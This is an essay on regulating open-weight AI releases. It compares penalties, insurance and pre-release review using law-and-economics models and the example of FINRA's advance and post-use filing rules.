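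Even a financially healthy developer may not care about expulsion if it expects one decisive gain. It might believe that a release will make its model the one everybody builds on, or that the founders can sell the company at a high price before any hearing. B is then very large, and the future benefits of membership matter less. The developer may also expect to become too important to exclude. If it is right, the body will settle for a milder penalty, and expulsion is less likely than the rules suggest.

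Finally, membership may be worth little. Under the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal, a developer outside the scheme could presumably go on selling its models. If access to the US market required passing a review, exclusion would seriously harm a company with many American customers but barely affect one with none. Even then, an expelled open-weight developer would keep some influence, because others could continue to use and host the models it had already published.

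Ball's proposal shows how lawmakers might make membership more valuable. Developers who chose to join a private oversight body licensed by the government would gain protection from tort suits (private claims for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models. That sounds especially attractive to open-weight developers, who cannot control what users do. But a developer gives up little by staying outside if courts can rarely trace harm to it or if it has few assets to lose. Ball would also let the government license several competing bodies, so a developer expelled from one could apply to another unless the bodies honoured one another's expulsions.

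Another drawback of expulsion is that the body can use it only once against a developer. After that, the developer has no membership left to lose and less reason to share information about its next model. A suspension takes away less, but the developer still has a membership to protect.

### Ways of making the threat stronger

Some disasters would be too large for any developer to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed dealing with them through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual loss. Courts would impose these damages after smaller accidents, or near misses, in which the developer's conduct also created a risk of catastrophe, so that the developer would pay for the risk while it was still solvent.

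Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster and a 10% chance of a minor incident that causes $20 million of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $500 million, but a developer with $6 billion in assets expects to lose only $60 million from it. A court could make up the difference by awarding $5 billion in punitive damages if the minor incident occurred, because a 10% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. Since near misses are more common than disasters, punishing them this way raises both the probability of a penalty (p) and its size (S).

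A developer with $1 billion in assets, however, would still expect to lose only $100 million from the punitive award, because its assets limit what it can pay even when the accident is smaller. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call punitive damages the typical remedy when defendants escape being sued. If only one victim in four sues successfully, awarding four times the damages restores the incentive, provided that the defendant can pay. Courts also limit how far punitive damages may exceed the actual loss, and in this example the ratio is 250 to 1. The proposal also needs a near miss that somebody can trace to the model, and a court willing to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen. It seems most useful against rich developers whose models cause visible small accidents first.

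Personal liability for executives addresses the asset ceiling more directly. The threat of prison can deter a chief executive even when the company has no money, and Shavell suggests that criminal sanctions can influence people who would ignore a threat to their assets. A fine on an executive deters less, because the company may reimburse it and the executive's wealth is also limited. Prison raises S beyond what either the company or the executive could pay.

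The threat of prison may also lower p, the probability of punishment. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew, which is difficult when dozens of employees contributed to a release, and juries may hesitate to imprison someone for what a stranger did with a file. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, which could help with proof because a named person would have vouched for the contents. Becker and Shavell both stress that prison burdens society as well as the prisoner, which is a reason to reserve it for deliberate violations. The threat of prison also has little effect on executives who sincerely believe their model is safe, or who live where the court cannot reach them.

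Damage to a developer's reputation can punish it without a court ruling. If customers leave as soon as they hear that the developer has ignored a safety rule, the loss is quick, so d is close to 1, and no statute limits it. Publicity can also raise p by encouraging employees or outside testers to report what they know. But the harm from a bad reputation depends on future business, so this deterrent fails in much the same cases as expulsion: a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose, and one expecting a decisive win thinks it can withstand the loss. OctoAI's advertising of the withdrawn WizardLM-2 also suggests that notoriety does not always drive users away. Some users would probably admire a developer for publishing a powerful model against a regulator's wishes.

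Compulsory insurance goes furthest towards removing the asset ceiling, because an insurer can pay damages that the developer cannot. The developer must pay a premium for the risk before any harm occurs, whereas a penalty is uncertain and comes later. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he would never have borne himself.

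*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that a duty to insure tends to make parties more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when insurers cannot. In the simple model of Shavell's 1986 article, a fully insured party takes no care at all if its premium does not depend on its behaviour. Open weights have an advantage here because most of the care a developer can take comes before publication, in choosing the training data and testing for misuse, and an insurer could inspect that work before agreeing to cover the release.

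Insurance against catastrophic misuse of a published model is hard to price because insurers normally rely on past claims, and almost none exist. No insurer can promise to pay for an unlimited disaster, so the ceiling rises to the policy limit but does not disappear. Premiums also reflect only the damages that courts are likely to award, so if nobody can trace the harm, insurance will be cheap even for a dangerous model. Insurance raises the S that a small developer effectively faces, but it does not raise the chance that a victim wins.

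Compulsory insurance would also keep some developers out. Shavell makes a related objection to minimum asset requirements. His example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An owner who could comfortably pay for the expected losses might still fail a $2 million asset test. Insurance is fairer in this respect because the premium depends on the expected loss, but a university group or a volunteer project might not find an insurer willing to quote one. If the law forbids publication without insurance, that group needs an insurer's approval before it can upload its weights, which makes the insurer a reviewer.

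## When a review before release is worth its delay and its mistakes

A review before release might stop a developer that no penalty can deter, but it delays harmless models too, and reviewers will sometimes approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one.

### Four tests for choosing a safety rule

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that whether society should control a risk through safety rules or liability depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. He thought governments had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

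The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and may never be sued if nobody can trace that harm. Both possibilities favour a rule that stops a release beforehand, because such a rule doesn't depend on the developer's money or on tracing the harm.

Knowledge is more evenly balanced between the developer and the government. The developer knows how it trained the model and what it found in testing, which favors letting it decide how careful to be and making it pay if it decides badly. But much of the danger of a published model depends on what attackers are planning and what equipment they have, and a government may know more about that. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) covers a similar case, in which each firm knows its own circumstances and only the regulator knows a risk factor common to all of them. If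 firms underestimate the common factor, they take too little care, and a rule can correct that. An industry body would have this advantage only if the government shared what it knew.

Liability also depends on what victims know, as Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. A victim of misused open weights may not know how the harm happened, while someone hit by a car usually does.

Administrative cost is usually the best argument for liability, because courts do nothing until harm occurs, while reviewers have to examine every release the rule covers. But court cases are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. The number of releases matters most. Nobody could review every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, but reviewing a dozen frontier releases a year looks affordable, which is a reason to keep the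 rule narrow.

Shavell shows that negligence, the usual form of liability, makes people careful enough but still lets them do dangerous things too often, because they do not pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care. Suppose a developer runs every recommended test and still faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer has no financial reason to consider it when deciding whether to publish, unless a court would treat publication itself as careless. Strict liability would make the developer account for the harm, but only up to the value of its assets.

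Together, these considerations favour some rule before release for the few models that could do catastrophic harm. The rule could be a duty to run certain tests before publishing, rather than pre-clearance. Such a duty would count as regulation in Shavell's model, which treats regulation as a standard that a party must meet before it may act.

### How strict a rule should be when liability also applies

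Shavell found that combining a rule with liability is generally better than using either alone, and that liability allows the rule to be milder. The regulator in his model cannot tell firms apart, so it must set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

Suppose two hypothetical developers have models that could cause $4 million and $100 million of harm, and a developer that spends x million dollars on safety reduces the chance of harm to 1/(1 + x). Society's total cost, which is safety spending plus expected harm, is lowest when the first developer spends $1 million and the second spends $9 million. A regulator that must set the same figure for both would choose about $6.2 million each.

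If courts also make developers pay in 64% of cases, the more dangerous developer will choose to spend $7 million to reduce its expected damages. The regulator then no longer needs a high standard to control that developer, and can lower the standard to $1 million, which suits the safer one.

If victims succeed in only 7.5% of cases, however, the more dangerous developer will spend only about $1.7 million. The regulator should then keep the standard at $6.2 million, as if liability did not exist. This is Shavell's result that liability adds nothing to the rule when parties very often escape suit or can pay very little. Catastrophic misuse of open weights is probably such a case.

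*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that firms can pay and that victims sue. In its model, a firm does not know how much care a court will later demand. Extra care reduces both the expected cost of accidents and the chance that a court will find the firm negligent. If the firm has a fairly good idea of the legal standard, a little more care makes it much safer from liability, so it tends to take too much care. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes its risk of liability, so it takes too little.

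Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. Courts have had even less practice deciding what a careful developer does before publishing weights.

A minimum safety standard makes firms in this model more careful, because they know that no court will demand less. That helps if they were taking too little care and does harm if they were already taking too much. Kolstad and colleagues also concluded that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability pushes firms above the minimum. The exception is harms for which a lawsuit has no chance of success, where the minimum would have to equal the ideal level. They suggested that this might happen when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

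The model assumes that regulators set the standard correctly and always enforce it, which is optimistic. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, added that the argument needs one more assumption, though a mild one.

### What can be learned by waiting

Neither of these accounts deals with irreversibility. Two articles from 1974 do: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Because development cannot be undone, keeping the choice open by waiting has value even to someone who does not mind risk, and a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits that value.

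Delaying a release for review is valuable only because the review might reveal something that would change the decision to publish. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion to society if it is safe and would do a net $100 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing it today has an expected value of $1.97 billion. If a month's delay costs $0.2 billion and a perfect test during that month would reveal any danger in time to withhold the model, waiting raises the expected value to $2.77 billion. A month's delay without testing would leave the developer with the same choice and reduce the expected value of publishing to $1.77 billion.

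A waiting period is worth having only if someone uses it to examine the model. While the weights are still private, reviewers can try to retrain the model for harm or compare it with what is already public, but they cannot find out what a million users will do with it.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the harder case where new information arrives only after an activity has begun and the activity is costly to undo. Developers can partly avoid this difficulty by offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights.

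### An invented review, with its errors

Real tests miss things and raise false alarms. Suppose the review catches 60% of the dangerous models that the developer's own tests have missed, and wrongly blocks 5% of safe models for good. The other figures stay the same. The review is worth having if

r × H × c > D + (1 − r) × f × V

where r is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the net harm it would do, c is the share of dangerous models the review catches, D is the cost of delay, f is the share of safe models it blocks, and V is the value of a safe model.

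The left side is 1% of $100 billion, multiplied by 60%, or $0.6 billion. The right side is $0.2 billion for the delay plus about $0.15 billion for mistaken refusals, or roughly $0.35 billion. The review's benefit therefore exceeds its cost by about $0.25 billion per release. If the other figures stay fixed, the review breaks even when the harm is about $58 billion.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the result can reverse.

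| Change to the example | Harm avoided ($bn) | Cost of review ($bn) | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Withdrawal would stop 90% of the harm | 0.06 | 0.35 | No |
| Half the harm would happen anyway through other public models | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| The review catches only 30% of dangerous models | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| The delay costs twice as much | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes, narrowly |
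| The review blocks 15% of safe models | 0.60 | 0.65 | No |

The withdrawal row describes a hosted model. The same model justifies a review if the developer plans to publish the weights, but not if it plans to keep them on its own servers. This is the best argument for treating the two kinds of release differently. It assumes that the developer can withdraw the model quickly enough to prevent most of the harm, so it is weaker where an attacker needs only one answer from the model.

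Reviewers have a reason to refuse too often, because they will face an inquiry if they approve a model that later helps to kill people, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they block a safe one. In this example, the review stops being worthwhile once reviewers block more than about 13% of safe models. Letting developers fix a model and submit it again would reduce the damage, since a mistaken refusal would then delay the model's benefits rather than eliminate them.

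Nobody knows the value of r. If it is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the review would avoid only $6 million of expected harm and would waste money. But H is also uncertain. If the harm is a pandemic costing $10 trillion, an r of about one in 17,000 is enough to justify the same review. Disagreements about whether to review open-weight models are often about these two numbers, and better tests could at least narrow the disagreement about r.

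### Formal models of testing and withdrawal

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Emeric Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the sequence of testing, release and withdrawal. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, a firm can pay for tests whose results are public. After release, information keeps arriving, and a regulator can order the firm to withdraw the product once the news is bad enough. The firm earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

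The ideal policy in this model sets three thresholds for confidence that the product is good. The firm should abandon the project if confidence is below the lowest threshold and release the product if confidence is above the highest. After release, the product should come off the market if confidence falls to the middle threshold.

Which tools achieve this depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If it doesn't benefit them, the regulator can make the firm pay for all the harm a bad product does, so that the firm weighs costs and benefits as society would. If the benefits to others are modest, the best policy combines approval, withdrawal and some liability. If they are large, the firm already has too little reason to develop the product, and liability would discourage it further. Henry and colleagues would then drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal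 more lenient than they would ideally be.

A reviewer should want stronger evidence before approving open weights, because they cannot be withdrawn and approval has to prevent all the harm that later correction would have limited. The basic model's case for lenient approval and no liability seems to cover open-weight developers, who give away much of the value they create, but it assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and ends the harm. With the figures from the invented example, and leaving aside further tests, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 2.9%. If withdrawal could prevent 90% of the harm, the limit would be about 23%.

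Henry and colleagues give aircraft as one example of lenient approval. They cite a 2015 audit which found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and they note that Boeing's 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days. The US government grounded the 737 MAX only after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but the grounding did prevent further flights. No regulator could similarly stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

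Three other papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider algorithms whose side effects on other people are very uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm. This is plausibly because tests can screen out disasters that a developer could never pay for, while liability gives it a reason to prevent the harms it could pay for. Harm from open weights is difficult to trace, which weakens liability, so more depends on the tests.

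In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be dangerous. They find that adoption should be gradual if society learns about the dangers over time. Surprisingly, they also find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

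Gans (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about speed in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. If they discover harms mainly by using AI in the real world, delaying adoption also delays the discovery, so faster adoption can be safer in the long run.

The disagreement is partly empirical, and the answer may differ by type of harm. Biologists can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen before the model is released, but a new kind of fraud may become visible only when criminals try it. Gans's case for speed is also stronger when adoption can be reversed, so it supports an early hosted release better than early publication of the weights.

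### Marginal risk and the months a refusal buys

In the table, the review also stops being worthwhile if half the harm would happen anyway through other public models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave this marginal-risk argument its usual form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked, and only then estimate how much risk open models added and how hard it would be to defend against. For most of the misuses they looked at, they found that existing research was not good enough to estimate the added risk. Their method is still useful, but that finding is out of date because the models have changed a great deal since early 2024.

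*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) turns the idea into a test for governments. Buytaert founded the open-source web software Drupal and describes himself as firmly on the side of open weights. He would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban that only moved the release to another country would fail this test. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the line, but he thought one eventually would.

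His comparison includes closed models, which needs some care. A hosted model may be able to plan a cyberattack, but if its operator blocks such requests and closes the accounts of people who keep trying, it helps an attacker much less than an equally capable open model. The reviewer should compare the new model with the help an attacker can actually get from existing models. Otherwise any open model less capable than the best hosted one would appear to add nothing.

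How much a refusal achieves also depends on how soon somebody else publishes a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Refusing the release of a model as capable as the best closed one might therefore delay open access to that level of ability by roughly half a year. Refusing a model that only matches existing open ones would achieve almost nothing.

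Suppose the harm in the invented example would build up evenly over five years, and another developer publishes an equally dangerous model six months after the refusal. The refusal then prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the benefit of the review drops to $0.06 billion, the same as for a hosted model. To justify the review, the refusal would have to keep such a model from being published for nearly three years.

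Harm may not build up evenly, though. Six months could be enough for software owners to fix the worst flaws that a model can find, in which case the refusal would prevent much more than a tenth of the harm. But the owners need to be told what the model found, so a reviewer that refuses a model and keeps its findings secret wastes most of the delay. Biological defences take longer to build, so refusing a model over biological risks helps less unless other developers also hold back.

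The estimates of the gap are limited as guides to policy because they describe how quickly open models caught up while developers were mostly free to publish. If several countries refused the same kinds of model, the gap would probably grow, and the effect of each refusal would last longer. If only the United States refused them, the gap might hardly change, since Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. He argues that American withdrawal from open weights would make the world less safe, because users would turn to Chinese models that may have weaker protections.

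An average gap can also hide an unusual model. Developers do not all improve in the same areas, and one may train a model far ahead in biology but ordinary at everything else. Refusing to release that model could matter for much longer than four to seven months. Reviewers who looked only at general rankings would miss it, so they have to test for the specific dangers that worry them.

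## How FINRA divides advance filing, later filing and punishment

FINRA, which Hassabis took as his model, reviews some advertisements by brokers before the public sees them and most afterwards, and it can punish a firm in either case. Its rules specify which firms must file in advance, and it has published figures on how well the system works.

### Who has to wait

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* covers what brokerage firms write to investors. Its filing duties mostly concern retail communications, which are anything a firm makes available to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, such as a website or a billboard. Rule 2220 covers options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. FINRA's *Advertising Rules Filing Requirements* (2017) summarizes the filing duties under both rules.

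| Rule | What the firm files | When | Must it wait for FINRA's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2210(c)(1)(A) | Public retail advertising in a firm's first year of membership | 10 business days before first use | No, only for the 10 days |
| 2210(c)(2) | Advertisements that rank a fund by a home-made measure, or that concern security futures (contracts to trade shares at a later date) | 10 business days before first use | Yes, and it must make any changes FINRA requires |
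| 2220(c)(1) | Options advertising used before the customer has the official document on options | 10 calendar days before first use | Yes, it needs approval |
| 2210(c)(3) | Most advertising for particular funds, and for some complex products | Within 10 business days after first use | No |

A qualified senior employee registered with FINRA usually has to approve a retail communication before the firm uses or files it, and the filing gives that person's name and the date of approval. The officer's certificate proposed in RAISE Act 2.0 would similarly attach a name to an AI developer's filings.

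A new firm faces a waiting period, but the paragraph on new firms does not require it to hold an advertisement until FINRA replies. A firm that has invented its own ranking faces pre-clearance, because it must withhold the advertisement until it has made FINRA's changes. It must also file the data behind the ranking. FINRA has good reason to be stricter with these firms, since a firm that can choose the measure can usually find one on which its fund does well.

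The distinction matters because FINRA often takes longer than 10 days. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), reviews of advertisements filed in advance took 40 business days on average in 2023 and 17 in 2025. Even in 2025, half took 13 days or more. As the rule is worded, many new firms could have started using an advertisement before FINRA finished reviewing it.

Copying that paragraph into a rule for open weights would leave a serious gap. If the waiting period were 30 days and the reviewers needed 40, the developer could publish on day 31, and the findings would arrive too late to keep the weights private. A late letter about an advertisement still helps, because the firm can take it down. A rule for weights would have to either let reviewers extend the period or require the developer to wait for an answer.

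Under FINRA's *New and Pending Member Firms*, a firm can ask for expedited review of an advertisement. If FINRA agrees, it sends its letter within three business days and charges $600 for the first 10 pages instead of $300. So most of the ordinary 17-day wait is probably time in a queue, which more staff would shorten. More staff would also shorten a queue of AI models awaiting review, but the experiments on each model would still take time.

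### Filing orders, spot checks and penalties

If FINRA decides that a firm has departed from the standards in Rule 2210, it can also order that firm to file all its communications, or those about certain products, at least 10 business days before use. FINRA must specify in the order what it covers and how long it lasts. The order takes effect 21 calendar days after FINRA serves it, and the firm can ask for a hearing before then. FINRA notes in its published answers on the rule that an order can cover material for institutional investors, which firms otherwise don't have to file.

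A filing order would be a useful penalty for an AI developer. It delays releases, so it works just as well when fines are capped or the developer has few assets, and a startup racing to publish may dread a delay more than a fine. The developer also remains a member, so the industry body would see its next model. As with institutional material, an order could cover releases that developers don't normally have to file, such as models below the usual capability threshold.

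The 21 days would be a loophole, though, because a developer that received notice of an order could use them to upload a finished model that fell outside the ordinary filing duty. An AI body would need to make its orders effective at once and hold the hearing afterwards. That is harder on a developer that turns out to have done nothing wrong, so the hearing would have to come quickly.

An order also depends on a poor record, and AI developers build up records slowly. The 593 firms behind FINRA's figures filed an average of 299 communications each over three years. The median firm filed only eight, so a few heavy advertisers account for much of that average, but FINRA still sees a lot of material from the firms that reach the most investors. A frontier developer may publish only a handful of open-weight models in the same time. By the time it has a poor record, the models behind that record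 are already in circulation.

FINRA can also spot-check any firm's written communications, and the firm must produce them by the date FINRA sets. For open-weight models, spot checks would be most valuable before publication. If a developer claimed that its next model fell below the threshold for review, for example, the industry body could ask for the test results while the developer still had the only copy of the weights. After publication, the same check could only help the body punish the developer and decide how to treat the next release.

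Firms that break the rules also face FINRA's ordinary penalties, from fines to expulsion, although some firms dispute whether the Constitution allows FINRA to impose them. FINRA (2026) publishes its disciplinary actions every month as a reminder to other firms. Its advertising figures include faulty filings but not the resulting penalties, so they can't be used to tell how much of firms' compliance comes from review and how much from fear of punishment.

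A favourable review letter means only that the advertisement appears consistent with the standards. The firm may mention the review only with the words "Reviewed by FINRA" or "FINRA Reviewed", and may not suggest that FINRA endorses the investment. An AI body should probably copy this restriction, because if developers could market a cleared model as officially safe, users might take fewer precautions and a mistaken clearance would do more damage.

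### What three years of filings show

From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 177,399 retail communications that its rules required firms to file. Firms filed 4,501 of them, about one in forty, before use. FINRA found 24% of these noncompliant, compared with 10% of the 172,898 filed after use. It counts technical slips as well as misleading claims as noncompliance.

So roughly 17,000 faulty advertisements had already reached investors by the time FINRA read them. Reviews of these filings took 15 business days on average in 2025, down from 38 in 2023. A firm that filed on the last permitted day could expect to run a faulty advertisement for about five weeks before hearing from FINRA.

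New firms account for most of the difference between 24% and 10%. They made 1,295 of the advance filings, and 889 of those, or 69%, were noncompliant. Without them, the noncompliance rate for advance filings drops to about 6%, lower than the rate for advertisements filed after use. These figures suggest that inexperience predicts noncompliance much better than the type of product does.

That comparison needs some care because new firms have to file all their widely distributed advertising, while established firms mostly file material about particular products, so FINRA sees a different mix from each. Firms may also be more careful when they know that FINRA will read an advertisement first. If so, the 6% is partly a result of advance review working, and not a sign that it was unnecessary.

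Inexperience would probably be a weaker guide for AI. It can matter, since the team that released WizardLM-2 by mistake did not know its own company's process well. But the most dangerous model of the year is more likely to come from an established developer with a great deal of computing power, and perhaps a spotless record, than from a small new laboratory. For open weights, a model's capabilities should count for more than who made it, although reviewers could still use a developer's record to decide how closely to check its tests.

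A filing duty can also miss the firms it is meant for. Of the 339 firms that joined FINRA during the three years, only 153 filed anything under the rule for new members. The others may have had nothing to advertise, or may have advertised without filing. Of the 153 that did file, about 60% waited at least 91 business days before filing their first advertisement. By then, more than a third of their year of advance filing had passed.

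The year could end before an AI developer had anything to publish, because building a first model can easily take that long. The industry body could avoid this by counting releases instead of months. For example, it could require a fuller review of a new developer's first two open-weight models.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

FINRA began a general review of its rules in 2025. In July 2026 it proposed several changes to Rule 2210, with public comments due by 11 September. One change would close the gap for new firms by starting their year of advance filing on the day of their first filing. Another would let firms file advertisements containing in-house fund rankings within 10 business days after first use, instead of holding them back for review.

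FINRA justifies the second change partly by the failure rate. It found 176 of 1,315 advertisements with home-made rankings noncompliant, or about 13%, and compares this with 24% for everything firms filed in advance. But new firms account for most of that 24%. A fairer comparison is with the fund advertisements that firms already file after use, which these would join. About 10% of those were noncompliant, so advertisements with home-made rankings seem to fail slightly more often.

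The change may still be sensible. FINRA concedes that more investors could act on misleading information before anyone corrects it, but it expects the harm to be small because faults are uncommon, its reviews have become faster, and firms would still face enforcement and the cost of correcting faults. This reasoning depends on FINRA's letter being able to affect advertisements already in circulation. Otherwise, a faster review after publication would not protect investors.

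The proposal would also end the general requirement that a senior employee approve every retail communication before use. Each firm would decide which categories need approval based on their risk. It would also train its staff and monitor the communications that don't need approval. One reason FINRA gives for the change is the speed and volume of AI-generated material.

FINRA is therefore moving towards later checks for established firms while tightening the advance check on new ones. It can adjust the timing because it has tens of thousands of past reviews to learn from. A body overseeing AI models would have to choose its first thresholds with almost no past reviews to guide it.

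### Permission for a public offering

A public offering of securities is more like a release of weights than an advertisement is, because it is a single event with a planned date. The company usually pays brokerage firms, called underwriters, to sell the securities to investors. FINRA's *5110. Corporate Financing Rule* forbids these firms to sell securities in a covered offering until they have filed the required documents and FINRA has given an opinion that it has no objection to the underwriting terms. If FINRA does not respond, the firms still may not sell, however long they have waited.

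The firms have to file with FINRA within three business days of any filing with the SEC or a state regulator, or at least 15 business days before sales begin if no regulator receives the documents. They submit their agreements with the company and estimates of the highest offering price and each item of their pay. FINRA keeps the documents confidential and checks whether the terms are unfair or unreasonable, partly against fixed limits. For example, the underwriters may not take an expense allowance of more than 3% of the proceeds without accounting for the expenses, or accept payment in a form that nobody can value.

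FINRA's opinion covers very little else. According to a 2019 federal notice about the rule (reproduced by Justia, 2019), FINRA does not approve or disapprove an offering, or decide whether it complies with federal or state law. A company may therefore be a bad investment and still receive a no-objection opinion. The latest amendments, which the SEC approved on 24 July 2026, leave the review just as narrow. The changes to Rule 5110 clarify what counts as underwriters' pay and how to value it (FINRA, 2026). The amendments take effect on 21 December 2026, according to FINRA's *Notices*. King & Spalding's *FINRA Rule 5110 and Rule 5123 Amendments Approved by the SEC* (2026) describes them as targeted rather than comprehensive.

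Rule 5110 is the better model for timing a review of weights. It ties permission to one event and requires an answer from the reviewer, so a release could not go ahead by default because the reviewer was slow. Under the rule, an industry body and a government agency also examine the same event at about the same time but ask different questions. An AI developer could file with both, and the industry body would judge the quality of the developer's tests while the agency considered threats that only the government knows about.

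A no-objection opinion as narrow as FINRA's could confirm that the developer had run the required tests on the final version of the model and reported the results honestly. Reviewers could decide this fairly quickly, and a developer would find it hard to call the decision arbitrary. But the opinion would not establish that the model was safe, and a dangerous model would pass if none of the required tests measured the danger. If the industry body also judged how dangerous the model was, it would be doing something that FINRA deliberately avoids under Rule 5110.

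The rule also works through underwriters, which are FINRA members and which most companies need in order to go public. A developer can publish weights without anyone's help. The nearest equivalent to an underwriter is a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which could refuse to carry a model that had not received an opinion. That would stop a developer that wanted a normal launch with a large audience, but not one willing to use BitTorrent.

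### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

FINRA can deal with most advertising after it appears because much of the harm can be undone. The firm can withdraw a misleading advertisement and publish a correction, and FINRA can order it to repay customers who lost money. This doesn't always work, because a customer may have sold a house to buy the investment, or the firm may have no money left. But the loss is financial, so a payment can make up for it at least in principle, and withdrawing the advertisement prevents more people from being misled. If a published model helps someone carry out an attack, payment and withdrawal do little to repair the harm or prevent more of it.

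Reviewing a model also takes different work from reviewing an advertisement. FINRA's reviewer can usually tell from an advertisement's text and any supporting data whether it promises too much or leaves out a risk. A model's reviewer cannot learn this by reading the weights, and has to run the model, try to get dangerous answers from it and retrain copies to see what an attacker could make of them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, the reviewer may find no danger only because they did not try the right method. A review letter about a model would have to describe the tests behind it, because "appears consistent with applicable standards" would mean little on its own.

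Small changes are also easier to judge in an advertisement than in a model. A firm doesn't have to refile an advertisement that it reuses without material change, and FINRA has confirmed that new colours or a new mobile layout don't require refiling. A compressed copy of a cleared model might qualify for similar treatment. But a developer that publishes a retrained version should normally have to file again, even if nearly all the weights have barely changed, because retraining may have removed the safeguards that the reviewers relied on.

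FINRA's reviewers also apply a standard that the industry has known for decades. Communications must be fair and balanced, and they may not exaggerate or mislead. Applying this standard takes judgement, but firms and reviewers have thousands of past cases to guide them. No comparable body of decisions exists on how much help an AI model may give with a pathogen.

Settled standards can also be slow to change. Rule 2210 has long prohibited most predictions of how an investment will perform. In early 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed to allow them if firms derived them carefully from a sound basis. After public comments, it removed an explicit requirement that the assumptions have a reasonable basis, reasoning that the rule's general standards already gave equivalent protection. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027, almost a year after the SEC published the proposal. That delay is tolerable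 for advertising, but an AI body that took a year to replace an outdated test would spend that year clearing new models with a test it knew was inadequate.

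## What mergers and medicines show about moving from punishment to advance review

FINRA can check most advertisements after they appear because a firm can still correct them. US regulators once also dealt with mergers after they closed and medicines after they went on sale. Congress added advance review in both fields after remedies had repeatedly come too late.

### Why completed mergers were hard to undo

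American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for decades companies did not have to tell the government before they merged. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, many rivals held "midnight mergers", combining quietly in the hope that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone found out. A developer could do much the same by uploading a model's weights before a regulator has time to object.

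Even when the government sued and won, the remedy could take years. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that El Paso, then California's only out-of-state gas supplier, had unlawfully acquired Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had been trying to enter the California market. The Court ordered El Paso to give the company up. El Paso and the government then agreed on a plan to move the assets to a new company, but the Court rejected it in 1967 because it did not meet the aim of restoring competition in California. The parties were still arguing before the Court about how to carry out the order in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1969), five years after the government's victory.

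*The Antimerger Law* (Elzinga, 1969) asked whether such victories achieved much. Elzinga's dissertation on the subject covers 39 cases. He rated the relief as successful in 6 and sufficient in 4, together about a quarter of the cases, and as deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. When he also considered how long the relief took, more than three-quarters of the cases counted as unsuccessful.

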